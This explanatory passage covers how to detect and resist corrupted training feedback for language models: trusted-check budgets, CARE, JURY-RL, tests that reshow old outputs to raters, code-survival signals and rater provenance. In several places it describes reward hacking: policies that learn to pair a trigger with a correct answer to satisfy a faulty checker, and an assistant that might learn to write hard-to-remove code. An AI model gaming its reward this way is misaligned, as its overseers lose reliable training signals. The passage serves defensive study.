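A related problem arises when developers have a language model write several responses and keep the one a reward model scores highest. This tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses unlike the language model's usual ones, on the assumption that the reward model is accurate only for typical responses.

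### Paying for a few trusted checks

*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) notes that tasks with known answers can be difficult and costly to obtain, and that they give workers extra work. Developers therefore want to know how few of these tasks they need.

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays. For an error that caused a collapse, this only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took the perfect checker on every second step. Each run lasted 500 steps and scored 256 outputs per step, so checking every tenth step took 12,800 trusted checks and checking every second step took 64,000. A program can easily do this for arithmetic, but a company couldn't pay people to review that much code.

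In most cases the policy also kept the behaviour that the faulty checker wrongly accepted. It learned to combine the trigger with a correct answer, which both checkers accepted. Because the faulty checker then accepted everything, its steps provided no learning signal, and nearly all of the learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

It may be cheaper to choose which outputs to check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on mathematics problems using the model's own majority vote as the answer key, but bought the true answer for 20% of the problems. To measure how useful a true answer would be, they compared the advantages it gives, A, with those from the majority vote, Ã:

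$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. If the majority answer is right, the two sets of advantages are identical, s is 0, and buying the answer wastes money. If all eight answers are wrong and four agree, s is 2.8. If four agree on a wrong answer but two others are right, s is 5.0, because the vote penalizes the right answers and rewards the four wrong ones that match. The best problems to check are therefore those where the model is usually wrong but sometimes right.

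Calculating s requires the true answer, so the researchers trained small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activity, response lengths and spread of answers. Their method, CARE, obtains true answers for the problems with the highest predicted s, keeps the majority vote where it looks reliable, and drops the remaining problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

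| Source of the answer key | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True answers for the 20% with the highest actual s | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE, also with 20% | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| True answers for every problem | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

In Gupta and Joshi's summary of this result, targeted labels prevented collapse and random labels did not. The table suggests that targeting is only part of the explanation. On the smallest model, choosing problems by their actual s was no better than choosing at random, and CARE beat selection by actual s on all three models even though it used only an estimate of s. The main difference is that CARE also discards suspect votes. Random labelling also did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased answers.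 A few trusted checks may help little if most of the bad feedback stays in the training data.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker instead of purchased answers. The model answers each question eight times, and a separate system tries to prove the most common answer in Lean. If it succeeds, the responses with that answer get a reward. If it fails, that answer gets a small penalty, and the other answers share rewards and penalties according to how common they are. The method needs only one verification per question.

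On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.40 with this method, 35.56 with true answers and 32.64 with plain majority voting. The results for two larger models were similar, with the proof-checked vote matching true answers on one and scoring 0.3 points higher on the other. The method did this well even though about 15% of the answers the check accepted were wrong, mostly because of mistakes made before the proof, such as in translating the question into Lean.

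One comparison suggests caution about such small differences. Another version rewarded the majority answer whether or not the system could prove it. As described, this is the same as plain majority voting, but it scored 28.26, more than four points lower than plain majority voting, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 34.16 compared with 41.42. Either the runs differed in some other way or results can vary by several points from run to run.

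Trusted data can also constrain how a model changes. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of a model's updates changes much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions from a clean reference delayed the hacking in mathematics tasks, but a developer would need to have that reference first.

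For the coding assistant, the nearest equivalent of a proof is to have experienced developers review the new code by running it in the user's own project. If these reviewers approve about 80% of a random sample, while users appear to approve 70%, something is probably wrong with the recorded approvals. But the reviewers have to know what users now need. A reviewer who still tests against the old framework would approve code that no longer works for users, and the engineers would wrongly dismiss the users' accurate rejections as corrupt.

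### Showing old work to current users

Giving some users the previous version of the assistant held the model constant, but not the tasks or the rest of the product. A stricter test is to show people the exact outputs that earlier users judged.

Suppose the engineers choose 200 old outputs at random from months when approval was 80%. If nothing about the judging has changed, about 160 should win approval again. The standard error is

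$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, so a fall to 70% would be about three and a half standard errors. If the engineers raise an alarm at 150 approvals or fewer, they will have a false alarm about 5% of the time and catch a real fall to 70% about 95% of the time.

The sample has to include outputs that users originally rejected. People disagree, so some honest users will reject work that others approved. If the engineers resubmitted only approved outputs, the approval rate would drop below 100% even if nothing had changed. The new judges' verdicts could also differ because they didn't make the original requests. Running the test every week would give the engineers a baseline that already includes this effect.

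They can learn more by mixing the old outputs with new ones, without labels. The next table shows how they might read the results, ignoring chance variation.

| Approval of old outputs | Approval of new outputs | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | The assistant got worse or its tasks got harder, or hostile raters recognise the old outputs |
| 70% | 70% | Users' needs changed, or some raters or their recorded answers are corrupt |
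| 80% | 80% | The fall comes from something the test avoided, such as a faulty approval box or accounts that didn't take part |
| 70% | 80% | Users' needs changed but the assistant has kept up, so the fall in live approvals has another cause |

If approval of the old outputs falls, worse work and harder tasks can't be the whole explanation, because neither affects code written months ago. Changed needs or hostile raters could still have caused the fall, since the 12.5% rate of hostile rejections that could explain the live approvals would also lower approval of the old outputs to 70%.

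Checking which old outputs lost approval can help distinguish a real change in needs from hostile feedback. Suppose half of them use the framework that has changed. A real change might lower approval of that half to 60% and leave the other half at 80%. Accounts that reject everything would instead lower both to 70%. With 100 outputs in each half, a 20-point gap is about three standard errors. Hostile accounts could imitate this pattern by rejecting only the framework code, but they would need to supply 25% of the verdicts on it instead of 12.5%.

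A more serious weakness is that attackers may notice the test. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research on online work platforms, warns that someone who runs many accounts may identify the test questions and disguise themselves. If all the hostile accounts recognise the old outputs and judge them honestly, approval of the old outputs stays at 80% while approval of the new ones falls to 70%. The test would then be worse than no test, because the engineers would conclude that the assistant had got worse and might train it on the false rejections.

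Old code can be easy to recognise, for example because it refers to old library versions or the attacker has seen it before. The engineers could choose outputs without such clues, but these would be the ones least affected by a change of framework.

### Waiting for the outcome

Cursor already tracks whether its model's edits remain in users' code. The coding assistant's engineers could likewise check whether each piece of code is still in place a month later. Suppose 90% of good code and 40% of bad code last that long. If 80% of the work is good, the overall survival rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If only 70% is good, the rate is 75%. This gap of 5 percentage points is half as large as the gap in approvals, but with 1,000 pieces of code it is still about four standard errors.

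If approvals have fallen and survival hasn't, the approvals are probably corrupt. If both have fallen, something real has probably changed. Combining this with the test on old outputs separates most of the explanations:

| Explanation | Old outputs, judged today | Survival of new code |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs changed | Falls | Falls |
| The assistant got worse or its tasks got harder | Steady | Falls |
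| Hostile raters who don't notice the test | Falls | Steady |
| Hostile raters who recognise old outputs | Steady | Steady |
| Faulty approval box | Falls only if the test uses the same box | Steady |

The drawback is that it takes about a month to learn whether the code lasted. The company retrains the assistant every week, so by then it will have trained on the suspect approvals about four more times. The company could stop using approvals for that month, but if users' needs really had changed, the assistant would be out of date throughout.

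Whether code survives can also be misleading. Users may keep faulty code because they haven't noticed the faults, or remove good code because they cancelled a project. Hostile accounts could delete everything the assistant writes, and they lose nothing by doing so if their projects are fake. Outcomes are harder to fake when they involve someone else, as when code runs in a product with paying customers.

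Rewarding survival directly would also be risky, because the assistant might learn to write code that is hard to remove. Using survival only to decide how much to trust the approvals should reduce the pressure to write such code but not eliminate it, since that decision still affects what the assistant learns.

### Separate groups of raters

The engineers can also test the approvals by having people whom an attacker is unlikely to have reached judge the same work. If a second group's verdicts differ, the engineers can tell that something is wrong, but not which group is wrong. Under Everitt and colleagues' condition, they would need three groups if one may be corrupt and five if two may be.

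Those numbers assume the groups don't share a source of error, but Kohli's model judges did, and so did Wen and colleagues' human evaluators. Three groups recruited from different websites could still share workers or rely on the same chatbot for their answers, which would make them closer to one independent group than to three.

Groups also differ in how trustworthy they are. Tests for AI agents flagged 6% of respondents recruited on Prolific and 41% of those on Mechanical Turk. Suppose a Prolific group judged the assistant's work before and after the fall, and its approval also dropped from 80% to 70%. Even if 6% of its verdicts were hostile each time, honest approval would have been at least 78.7% before and at most 74.5% after, a fall of at least 4.3 points. If 41% were hostile each time, hostile verdicts could account for the whole drop.

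This gives a limit on contamination that the approvals alone can't provide. The limit is only rough, because those tests looked for AI agents and would miss a person who reads everything carefully and then lies.

### Records of who approved what

A total of 700 approvals and 300 rejections doesn't show whether the rejections came from everyone or from a few accounts. Engineers can check this if they record each verdict's source, or *provenance*. An honest user who rejects one piece of work in five would reject ten in a row by chance only about once in ten million times. If 125 accounts have each done so, and the other users still approve 80% of the work, the fall in approval comes from those accounts.

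Accurate complaints about Anthropic's routing bug could have produced the same pattern, so the accounts aren't necessarily hostile. The record therefore needs to include the product version, server and task type as well as the account. If the 125 accounts all used the same server, the engineers should look for a fault there before discarding anyone's feedback.

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods for checking online workers, describes ways to find workers who collude. Some look for raters whose answers depend strongly on one another across many tasks, and others use records of which workers have done the same tasks before. These methods need a history, so an attacker who uses each account only once leaves very little to analyse. A company that ignores all new accounts to prevent this will also ignore its new customers.

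Reliable records don't guarantee honest verdicts either. *AVeCQ* (2023) describes a crowdsourcing system that keeps workers anonymous but lets others verify records of their quality. But the person who posts a task can skew its final answer by colluding with just two workers, and sometimes pay less as a result. Workers also check only their own quality scores, so someone whose score is too high has no reason to object. *AVeCQ* suggests paying outsiders to check the records, which could expose a false score but not an agreement between two workers about what to answer.
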